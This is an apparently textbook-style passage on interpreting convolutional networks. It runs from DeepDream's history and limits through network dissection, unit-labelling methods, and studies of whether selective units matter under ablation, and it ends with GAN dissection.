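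Miller describes an early DeepDream picture in which a couple of spiders appeared in the background, and he concludes that the machine had seen them there. Some unit may have responded weakly to a spider-like shape in the original photograph, or the first steps may have created such a shape by chance and later steps amplified it. The finished picture is consistent with both explanations, but the activations for the original photograph could help to decide between them.

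DeepDream is similar to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds, in that both start from a slight resemblance to something familiar. Unlike a person looking at a cloud, however, DeepDream alters the image. *Prolegomena to a Post-Aesthetics of Artificial Imaginations* (2024) notes another difference, which is that people pick a figure out of a pattern, while DeepDream fills the entire image. The artist Memo Akten argues in *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015) that there is no such thing as a "puppy-slug". He says the algorithm amplifies puppy-like and slug-like features, and viewers then recognize an animal in them.

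The word "dream" fits best when the process starts from noise, since no photograph supplies the content. The octaves and the zoom produce much of the fractal look, whichever network is used, so Mordvintsev and colleagues overstated the network's role when they called such pictures purely the result of the neural network.

### What the pictures say about a network

DeepDream gives a rough idea of how complex a layer's features are, and it can expose a bias in the training data, as it did with the dogs. It is much less useful for finding out what a particular unit does, because the objective adds up all the channels in a layer at every position. The notebook's default InceptionV1 layer has 512 channels, so a dog's eye in the picture can't be attributed to any one of them.

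The absence of a feature from DeepDream pictures is even weaker evidence about what a network has learned than its presence. DeepDream pictures from ImageNet networks contain few people, yet Yosinski and colleagues found a channel in AlexNet that responded to human faces. A feature like this may not appear because other channels respond more strongly.

The strength of a channel is partly arbitrary, too. Doubling a channel's filter weights and bias while halving the next layer's weights on that channel leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But it doubles both the channel's activation and its gradient, so the channel's term in DeepDream's gradient becomes four times as large. Two networks that give identical outputs for every image can therefore produce different dreams, and a feature's prominence in the picture doesn't measure its importance to the classification.

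Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that their techniques help to explain how networks classify, to improve architectures and to check what a network has learned. Their examples best support the last claim. They gave no example of an improved architecture, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had used their projections to redesign AlexNet's first layers.

### From a late-night experiment to an auction

Mordvintsev worked on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of Google's results, and studied neural networks on the side. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he woke from a nightmare and at 2 a.m. tried an idea he had had for a while, which was to increase a photograph's resolution by having a network add detail. The network added detail of a kind he did not expect. Miller and the gallery Verse, in its notes on a later work by Mordvintsev,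 both date that night to 18 May 2015. One of the early pictures that Bailey published is dated 16 May, so related experiments may have begun slightly earlier.

One of the first photographs Mordvintsev used showed a beagle and a kitten. According to Miller, Mordvintsev fed the network only the part with the kitten and got a beast with extra eyes on its head and haunches. Mordvintsev put several pictures on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly.

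In June an unexplained picture appeared on Reddit. Next Nature's *Computer Generated… Errrmm?* (2015) described it as a cross between a squirrel, a sea lion and a slug, with a caption saying a computer had generated it "on its own". VICE's *Was This Psychedelic Image Made by Man or Machine?* reported that some users thought a human artist had faked it, while others cited research on convolutional networks and guessed its origin roughly correctly. Google's post followed on 18 June (VICE gives the 17th). On 1 July Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream - a code example for visualizing Neural Networks* (2015), citing interest from programmers and artists, and asked people to share their results under the tag #deepdream.

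To run the code, users had to install Caffe, a software package for neural networks, which Klingemann remembers as "a very painful hurdle". Web tools soon let people skip this step. Within about a week, the programmer Zain Shah had built a simple page for processing photographs and the Japanese group Psychic VR Lab had a Twitter bot, according to VICE's *Google's Psychedelic AI Art Takes Twitter by Storm*. Bailey recalls that the craze lasted about a month and that the look became kitsch because everyone could produce it.

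Artists kept working with the method for longer. Klingemann trained his own models and switched off selected activations to avoid the puppy-slugs. In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka (2016) names Akten, Kogan, Kyle McDonald and others who took up the method immediately, and announces an exhibition at the Gray Area Foundation in San Francisco for 26 February 2016. The exhibition showed 29 works, some made with related techniques such as style transfer, which gives one image the look of another. An auction raised almost $98,000 for the foundation, according to Gray Area. The most expensive work, at $8,000, was *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), which Akten made from a satellite view of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

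The headline *Google's Computers Are Making Thousands as Artists* (Brueck, 2016) credited the computers, though the article added that people had supplied the images. Gray Area's organizers spent months on the exhibition and its explanations, and put symbols beside the works to show which technique each artist had chosen.

### Ten years later

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* notes that people often cite DeepDream as a starting point of modern AI art. But in *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology* (Bauman, 2025), a published conversation, Mordvintsev called his contribution "quite small" and said that it brought to the public what specialists had been doing for a couple of years. Sims, who made computer art with simulated evolution in the 1990s, objected that small steps can have large effects when others build on them. The record supports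 both points, since Erhan and colleagues and Simonyan and colleagues had optimized images years before, but their pictures did not have a comparable effect.

In *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026) trace the art scene that formed in the mid-2010s to the arrival of deep learning after 2012 and to support from conferences, art institutions and technology companies. Many of the 30 artists they interviewed find systems released since 2020 harder to reshape for their own purposes. DeepDream was easy to reshape because a user could swap the network, the layer or the objective by changing a few lines of code. The Old Models Foundation runs an online archive where visitors can apply DeepDream with networks trained on ImageNet or on images of places and compare the results.

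DeepDream's effect on interpretability research is harder to measure. Mordvintsev told Bailey that many people had said they entered machine learning because of DeepDream, and that some had based a doctorate on it. These are anecdotes from the inventor, and they concern machine learning in general. A more direct link is that Mordvintsev and Olah went on to write *Feature Visualization* with Schubert. They made most of its pictures by optimizing one channel at a time, so each of those pictures corresponds to a known part of the network.

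## Matching units to named concepts with network dissection

Someone still has to look at the picture optimized for each channel and name it, which is slow for a network with thousands of channels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had paid online workers do a similar job with photographs instead of optimized pictures. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One had learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network's training labels named no objects.

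To find the part of a photograph that mattered to a unit, Zhou and colleagues covered the photograph with a small patch at about 5,000 positions, one at a time, and recorded the changes in activation. In the last pooling layer, this part was on average 72 pixels wide, although the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide. For each unit, workers saw these parts of the 60 photographs that activated it most. They wrote down a common theme and marked the images that did not fit. The share of images that fit is the unit's precision, and the researchers accepted a theme if the precision was above 75%. About 60% of the units in each layer passed.

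In that layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects. The ImageNet network had 15 units that responded to dogs.

Units that detect objects probably emerged because objects help the network tell scenes apart. When the researchers removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the wall in 28%. They also counted how many scene categories each object was most useful for recognizing. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with this count (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). Frequency and usefulness are also the two competing explanations for DeepDream's dogs, and for the object units in this scene network, usefulness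 fits better.

### How the method scores a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), replaced the workers with a dataset. Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset, merges five image collections and has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

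1. Run all the Broden images through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask by interpolating between its values (upsampling).
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with each concept's pixels, using intersection over union (IoU).
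6. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

As a formula, the score of unit k for concept c is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

where M_k is the set of pixels marked for the unit in an image and L_c is the set labelled with the concept. The sums run over all images with labels of the same category as c, so images without texture labels don't count against a texture. Suppose a unit's response covers 200 pixels, the concept covers 300, and they share 100. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, and the score is 100/400 = 0.25.

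That would be a high score in practice, partly because the maps in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, have only 13×13 values. Each value stands for a block about 17 pixels wide, so no unit's map can match an outline closely.

### Whether people accept the labels

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from the method and others from people. The test covered only "interpretable" units, meaning those for which raters had accepted a human description. The network was an AlexNet trained on scenes:

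| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the method found an acceptable label for about 138 units, which is 71% of 194 and 54% of the layer. At conv1, it found one for only about 21 of 96 units.

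*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, splits these results by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human labels for the same texture units, so most of those units responded to something people could name. The method had picked the wrong name or had no suitable one. For example, it labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

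### Comparing layers, networks and training

Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that at least one unit in a layer detects, and called this count the number of unique detectors. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in conv5. This agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus had seen in their projections.

ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that depth appears to make networks more interpretable. But the count also depends on how many units a layer has. When they replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with a simple average and tripled conv5 to 768 units, many more unique detectors appeared and accuracy hardly changed. Increasing conv5 to 2,048 units added few more. In the extended study, VGG ranked first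 when the researchers divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, so depth alone doesn't explain the ranking.

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. This may be because a scene contains many objects, but the counting method may also contribute. If 15 units respond to different dogs and the best match in Broden for each is "dog", they count as one unique detector.

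Self-supervised networks learn from images without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles or colouring grey photographs. They had many texture detectors but few object detectors, whereas a network trained to write captions had many object detectors. The colouring network, whose input had no colour, had almost no colour detectors. This supports the idea that units come to represent what the training task requires.

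Training methods also affected the number of detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, greatly reduced the number in AlexNet while slightly improving its accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network mix its units more freely, since randomly rotating conv5's axes removed 80% of the unique detectors.

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training batches of 256 images. Some units changed concepts during training. Two units in the extended study responded to roads before they became detectors for cars and airplanes. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Old and new concepts often had a similar shape, texture or colour, which suggests that retraining adapts existing filters.

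### What counts as a detector

With a cut-off of 0.04, a unit can match a concept with very little overlap. If the unit's strongest responses and the concept each cover 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough. If the concept covers 1,000 pixels, 43 of the unit's 100 pixels must fall on it. Some concepts are too common to pass at all. A unit's strongest responses cover about 0.5% of all pixels, so its score for a colour that covers 12.5% of all pixels can't exceed 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, even if all of the unit's pixels have that colour.

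Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. This supports the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a unit labelled "bus" detects buses. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden may be given the label of the closest concept in the dataset, and the method uses only the strongest 0.5% of each unit's activations.

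In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units across their whole range of activations. They recorded an ImageNet-trained AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. One unit looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies by the 2014 criterion, because 59 of its 60 strongest images showed monarchs. But a threshold that admitted only those 60 images would miss 95% of the 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues instead chose the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

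They also examined units that network dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet photographs that included 300 buses. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 25 units in one layer had this label. The unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly, and no unit had more than 58. On average, all 25 units responded more strongly to buses than to other things, but it is hard to justify calling them bus detectors. Some may respond to a feature that buses share with other objects, for which "bus" was the best match in Broden.

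Optimized images didn't make the units look more selective. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images per unit with the Plug & Play method and asked people whether they showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of conv5 units.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) present evidence against Gale and colleagues' position, though they do not reply to them directly. They replaced Broden's masks with a segmentation program that marks 1,825 concepts, and kept the top 1% of activations. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, they labeled one unit "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not seen. A threshold on its activation separated two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the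 average of the accuracy on airplanes and on everything else). Removing the 20 units most important to a scene class also cut accuracy on that class to near chance.

The airplane result is compatible with Gale and colleagues' objection. Suppose the unit is 85.6% accurate on both airplanes and other images, and 200 of 100,000 images are airplanes. About 171 airplanes would exceed the threshold, but so would 14.4% of the other 99,800 images, or about 14,370. Because airplanes are rare, nearly 99% of the images above the threshold would not be airplanes, even though the unit carries real information about airplanes. A high share of false positives above the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a unit has nothing to do with the concept. The missed monarchs are harder to explain, since rarity does not affect the share of monarchs that exceed a threshold.

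Another defence comes from the Distill essay *Curve Detectors*, which studies a simpler feature. It separates several claims that people make when they say a unit detects something. These include that the feature itself causes the response, rather than something correlated with it; that the unit responds to many variants of the feature; and that it has no other meaningful function. Nick Cammarata, one of the essay's authors, sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the InceptionV1 unit under study. Strong activations reliably meant curves. However, after correcting for how common each activation level is, most images he classified as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. The essay therefore gives no precision–recall curve, on the grounds that labelling errors would dominate the recall. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's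 average activation.

Weighting by activation makes sense if strong responses have the most influence on later layers, but it does not answer the objection about misses. Gale and colleagues call the required level of selectivity a matter of terminology, and they accept that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature more common in monarchs. Their results are best read as limiting what can be inferred from a label. The label "bus" means that buses are the closest match on the list for the unit's strongest responses, not that the unit responds to all buses or only to buses.

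### Formulas instead of single words

A unit that no single concept fits may match a combination of concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to test them all, so they used beam search, which at each step extends the ten best formulas so far with another concept and keeps the ten best results.

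For example, the unit with a 200-pixel response shares 100 pixels with a 300-pixel concept, which gives a score of 100/400 = 0.25. If another 80 of its pixels lie on a second concept that covers 100 pixels and does not overlap the first, the formula "first OR second" covers 400 pixels and shares 180 with the unit. The score rises to 180/420 = 0.43.

Mu and Andreas tested 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with logical formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring" with a score of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula, which included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general. Another unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", because Broden had no label for vertical rails.

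Some of the improvement is automatic, because the candidates include single concepts and adding more candidates can't lower the best score. A long formula can also join unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts.

Later work improved the search and widened the range of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided a unit's activations into several ranges and looked for a formula for each, which addresses the complaint that only the strongest responses count. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can miss the best formula and gives a search that is certain to find it. Even with a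 better search, compositional explanations can't find a concept that nobody has labelled, because they need images with labelled regions. *CoSy* (2024), which proposes a way to evaluate textual labels, notes this requirement.

### Labels in ordinary language

MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a phrase instead of choosing from a list. Its training data came from people who described what the 15 most activating images of a unit had in common. They covered about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three descriptions for each. MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

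log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of activating image regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.1 and 0.0001. The first term alone prefers "animals". With λ = 0.2, the value MILAN uses, the scores are −1.15 and −0.46, and "grass near animals" wins.

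On an AlexNet left out of the training data, MILAN scored 0.38 for text similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.24 for network dissection and 0.01 for compositional explanations. The compositional formulas scored lowest despite their better IoU, but the comparison isn't quite fair to them because network dissection used segmentation programs with a larger vocabulary. MILAN also made mistakes, such as labeling brass instruments as noodle dishes or describing the background instead of the highlighted region.

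*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs neither labelled regions nor human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors that can be compared:

1. For every image in a set and every concept in a list of words, multiply the image's vector by the concept's vector to get a matching score.
2. Record the unit's mean activation over all positions in each image.
3. Choose the concept whose matching scores across the images are most similar to the unit's activations.

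A researcher can extend the vocabulary by adding words, but the method matches whole images, so it can't check whether the unit responds to the object or to its surroundings. Any errors in CLIP's matching scores also affect the labels.

### How well the labels hold up

Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated the tests that researchers use to judge such labels. People who see only a unit's most activating images can't tell when a label is too broad, such as "animal" for the researchers' example unit, which responds to pets. Checking only whether the unit is active on images of the concept misses labels that are too narrow, because "dog" then scores as well as "pet".

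They turned this into two sanity checks, modelled on Adebayo and colleagues' checks for saliency maps. One randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds labels where they don't belong, which makes it too broad. A useful measure should fall in both cases. Only 5 of 18 measures did: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Passing is necessary but doesn't prove that a measure is good.

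This result supports network dissection's choice of score but weakens its human check, because raters saw only the strongest responses. The airplane unit's balanced accuracy has a similar weakness. If half of the 200 airplane images lost their labels, the unit would still respond to the labelled half as often as before, and adding the 100 unlabelled ones to the 99,800 other images would hardly change the accuracy on that group. The balanced accuracy would therefore barely change, but the IoU would fall by about half.

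Newer methods use large models to name units. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether models that process both images and text name units better when they also receive contrasting examples. Such examples are a sensible way to catch labels that are too broad. The paper covers ResNet channels and sparse autoencoder features, and includes a case study on skin lesions.

*LINE* (2026) improves its labels in rounds, using a language model to propose concepts and an image generator to create images of them. Because the concepts don't come from a fixed list, this largely removes Broden's limit on vocabulary. But the paper acknowledges that the method depends on both models having learned the concept, which is a problem for medical and satellite images. For a polysemantic neuron, the search may also cover only one of the things the neuron responds to and return a high-scoring label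 that omits the others.

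## Whether the network needs its interpretable units

A unit can have an accurate label without affecting the network's answers. A unit is interpretable if people can describe what it responds to, selective for a class if it responds to that class much more than to the others, and important if the output gets worse when it is removed. A wheel detector is interpretable, but it responds to cars, buses and tractors, so it isn't strongly selective for any one class. A unit that nobody can describe may be important because later layers give its output large weights.

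### Measuring selectivity and importance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. For example, means of 6 and 2 give (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

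A unit can have high selectivity without singling out one class. Suppose an ImageNet unit has a mean activation of 6 on each of the 120 dog breeds and 0 on the other 880 classes. Then μ_rest is about 0.71 and the selectivity is 0.79, although the unit doesn't distinguish one breed from another. A unit that responded equally to 400 animal classes would score 0.43 and be just as easy to name. Another weakness, noted by Morcos and colleagues, is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

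Researchers measured a unit's importance by ablation, which means setting its output to zero. In single-unit ablation, the researcher restores each unit before removing the next. In cumulative ablation, the researcher removes more and more units without restoring any, usually in random order, and plots accuracy against the number removed. Neither procedure involves retraining the network.

Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because a ReLU outputs zero when a feature is absent, whereas a constant average affects later layers as if the feature were faintly present in every image.

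### Networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, shuffling varying shares of the labels to force memorization. The networks that had memorized lost accuracy on their training images faster under cumulative ablation than those trained on true labels. The researchers had expected this because memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit a part the network needs. The memorizing networks also lost accuracy faster when random noise was added to all units, which disturbs combinations of units as well as individual ones.

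The pattern also held when the labels were not shuffled. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of CIFAR-10 networks, trained with 96 different settings, the area under the ablation curve had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it to find out which units matter. The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. The researchers concluded that selectivity predicts importance poorly, and that studying highly selective units or their optimized images "may be misleading".

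In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for a wider audience, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. The post treats "interpretable" and "selective" as the same thing, but the experiments measured only selectivity for a class. The paper itself leaves open whether the result extends to units that are selective for a feature, such as the wheel detector.

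### Accuracy one class at a time

Removing one unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class makes up 1/365 of the overall figure, so these two losses together lower it by about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 percentage points.

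For more than half of the units in the network's fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit would produce some large losses by chance, so the study also removed random directions in the same layer. Removing these lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less than removing units did.

The study confirmed the earlier finding that removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy. But removing them tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. How well a unit matched a visual concept also predicted damage to that class, though less strongly, perhaps because a unit for beds or trees contributes to many classes. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

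In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested how many units a class depends on, using the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes. They removed the layer's 512 units one at a time and ranked them by the damage to a given class on the training images, then measured the effects of removing groups on separate images. For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger groups had these effects:

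| Units removed | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort figures are balanced accuracies, like the one for the airplane unit, so a network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50%. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

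Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage their removal caused, regardless of whether they were interpretable. In a separate comparison, units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched visual concepts better than units that were important for one class or none. The most interpretable units in this layer therefore tended to be shared between classes, which is another reason not to use class selectivity as a measure of interpretability.

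The measurements hardly conflict once overall accuracy is separated from per-class accuracy. All three studies found that removing one unit, or even 20, can leave overall performance almost unchanged, and Morcos and colleagues did not report accuracy for individual classes. Their warning about selective units follows only if overall performance is the right measure. That measure is sensible for shrinking a network, but someone studying how a network recognizes bedrooms needs its accuracy on bedrooms. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interpret the dispute similarly in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that measuring a unit's selectivity and measuring its causal contribution answer different questions, and that neither is enough to explain the whole computation.

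### Why removing a unit can mislead

Removing one unit at a time can make important units look unimportant, because several units may carry the same information. Suppose two units each output 4 when they detect snow, and these outputs add up to a "ski resort" logit of 8. The next-highest logit is 3. Without one of the units, the "ski resort" logit is 4 and the answer stays the same, but without both it is 0 and the network gets the image wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, make this objection to the earlier experiments, including Morcos's own. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who also found that removing selective units one at a time did little, but whose cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

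Dropout can encourage such copies because it switches off random units during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. When *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* applied dropout to the fifth convolutional layer, removing single units there reduced accuracy on individual classes much less than it did without dropout, but removing units in the fourth layer reduced it more.

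Removing a unit can also change how the rest of the network behaves. Hu and colleagues report that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect partly reflects the disturbance to other regions. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a removed one, which makes the removed component look less important than it was.

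Removing groups of similar units together reduces the problem of copies. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed such groups from networks trained without labels and found separate recognition deficits for different categories. When they removed the face-selective units, recognition suffered more the more strongly those units had responded (a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the effect on recognition). *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz from an audio model affected genre classification, while removing random neurons did not.

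*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a readable unit from a language model had almost no effect on the model's next-word predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing a feature's direction from all units at once.

Without removing any units, Bau and colleagues found further evidence that the ones they had identified are important. They altered photographs imperceptibly to make the network misclassify them. When the network labelled an altered photograph of a ski resort "bedroom", its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less and its units for beds responded more. Across 1,000 such images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the new one.

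### Training for and against selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit, but it can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training loss:

loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With α = −1, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others on average, while a unit with a selectivity of 0.12 responds 1.27 times as strongly. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried,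 down to about 25% with α = 5.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They looked for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity around. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

These results show that a network can learn the task with much less class selectivity. But an ordinary network can still depend on the selective units it has learned to use, as the losses for bedrooms and ski resorts show. Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure how interpretable the penalized networks' units were.

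If networks don't need selectivity, it is puzzling that they learn it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in a 50-layer ResNet during training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It fell again over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

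Ranadive and colleagues found that removing selective units from the early and middle layers did more damage early in training than later, but at every stage it did less damage than removing random units. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers. Redundancy may explain part of the difference, because Ranadive and colleagues removed units cumulatively.

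Ranadive and colleagues found that a strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers harmed accuracy when applied from the start of training, but made little difference when it began after the first epoch. They conclude that the selective units in these layers of a trained network are left over from early training, when the network needed them. Early selectivity may not be strictly necessary, though, because a network slowly recovered when the researchers lifted the penalty after a few epochs. They don't know how early selectivity helps, and they tested mainly one architecture on one dataset.

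### Adding and removing objects in generated images

In a classifier, a tree unit responds to a tree that is already in the photograph. In an image generator the unit's activation comes before the picture, so switching it on or off tests whether it helps to produce the tree. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators learn to turn random numbers into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. For a set of units U and an object c, they measured the average causal effect:

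effect = E[s_c(image with U on)] − E[s_c(image with U off)]

where s_c marks the pixels that a segmentation program assigns to the object, and E is the average over images and positions. "Off" means zero and "on" means a fixed high value. If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the units on and 10% with them off, the effect is 0.2, before an adjustment for how common trees are.

In generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. The same method made tables and chairs smaller or sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as essential to a type of room. Redundancy could also explain the result if more than 20 units can draw a chair.

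A person took about ten minutes to find 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching these off reduced the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church pictures. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute to trees. Similarly, a unit that matched windows in a kitchen generator was sometimes inactive in pictures with large windows.

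Switching on 20 door units could add a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the building. Switching on the same units in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. The effect of these units therefore depends on the surrounding image content, and later layers can suppress it.

Forcing units on can change what a network recognizes as well as the images it generates. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), artificially activating 15% of a model's face-selective units made it detect a face in nearly every stimulus. This shows that the units can produce the answer "face", but the forced activity may be far stronger than any photograph would cause.

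## Single neurons or directions

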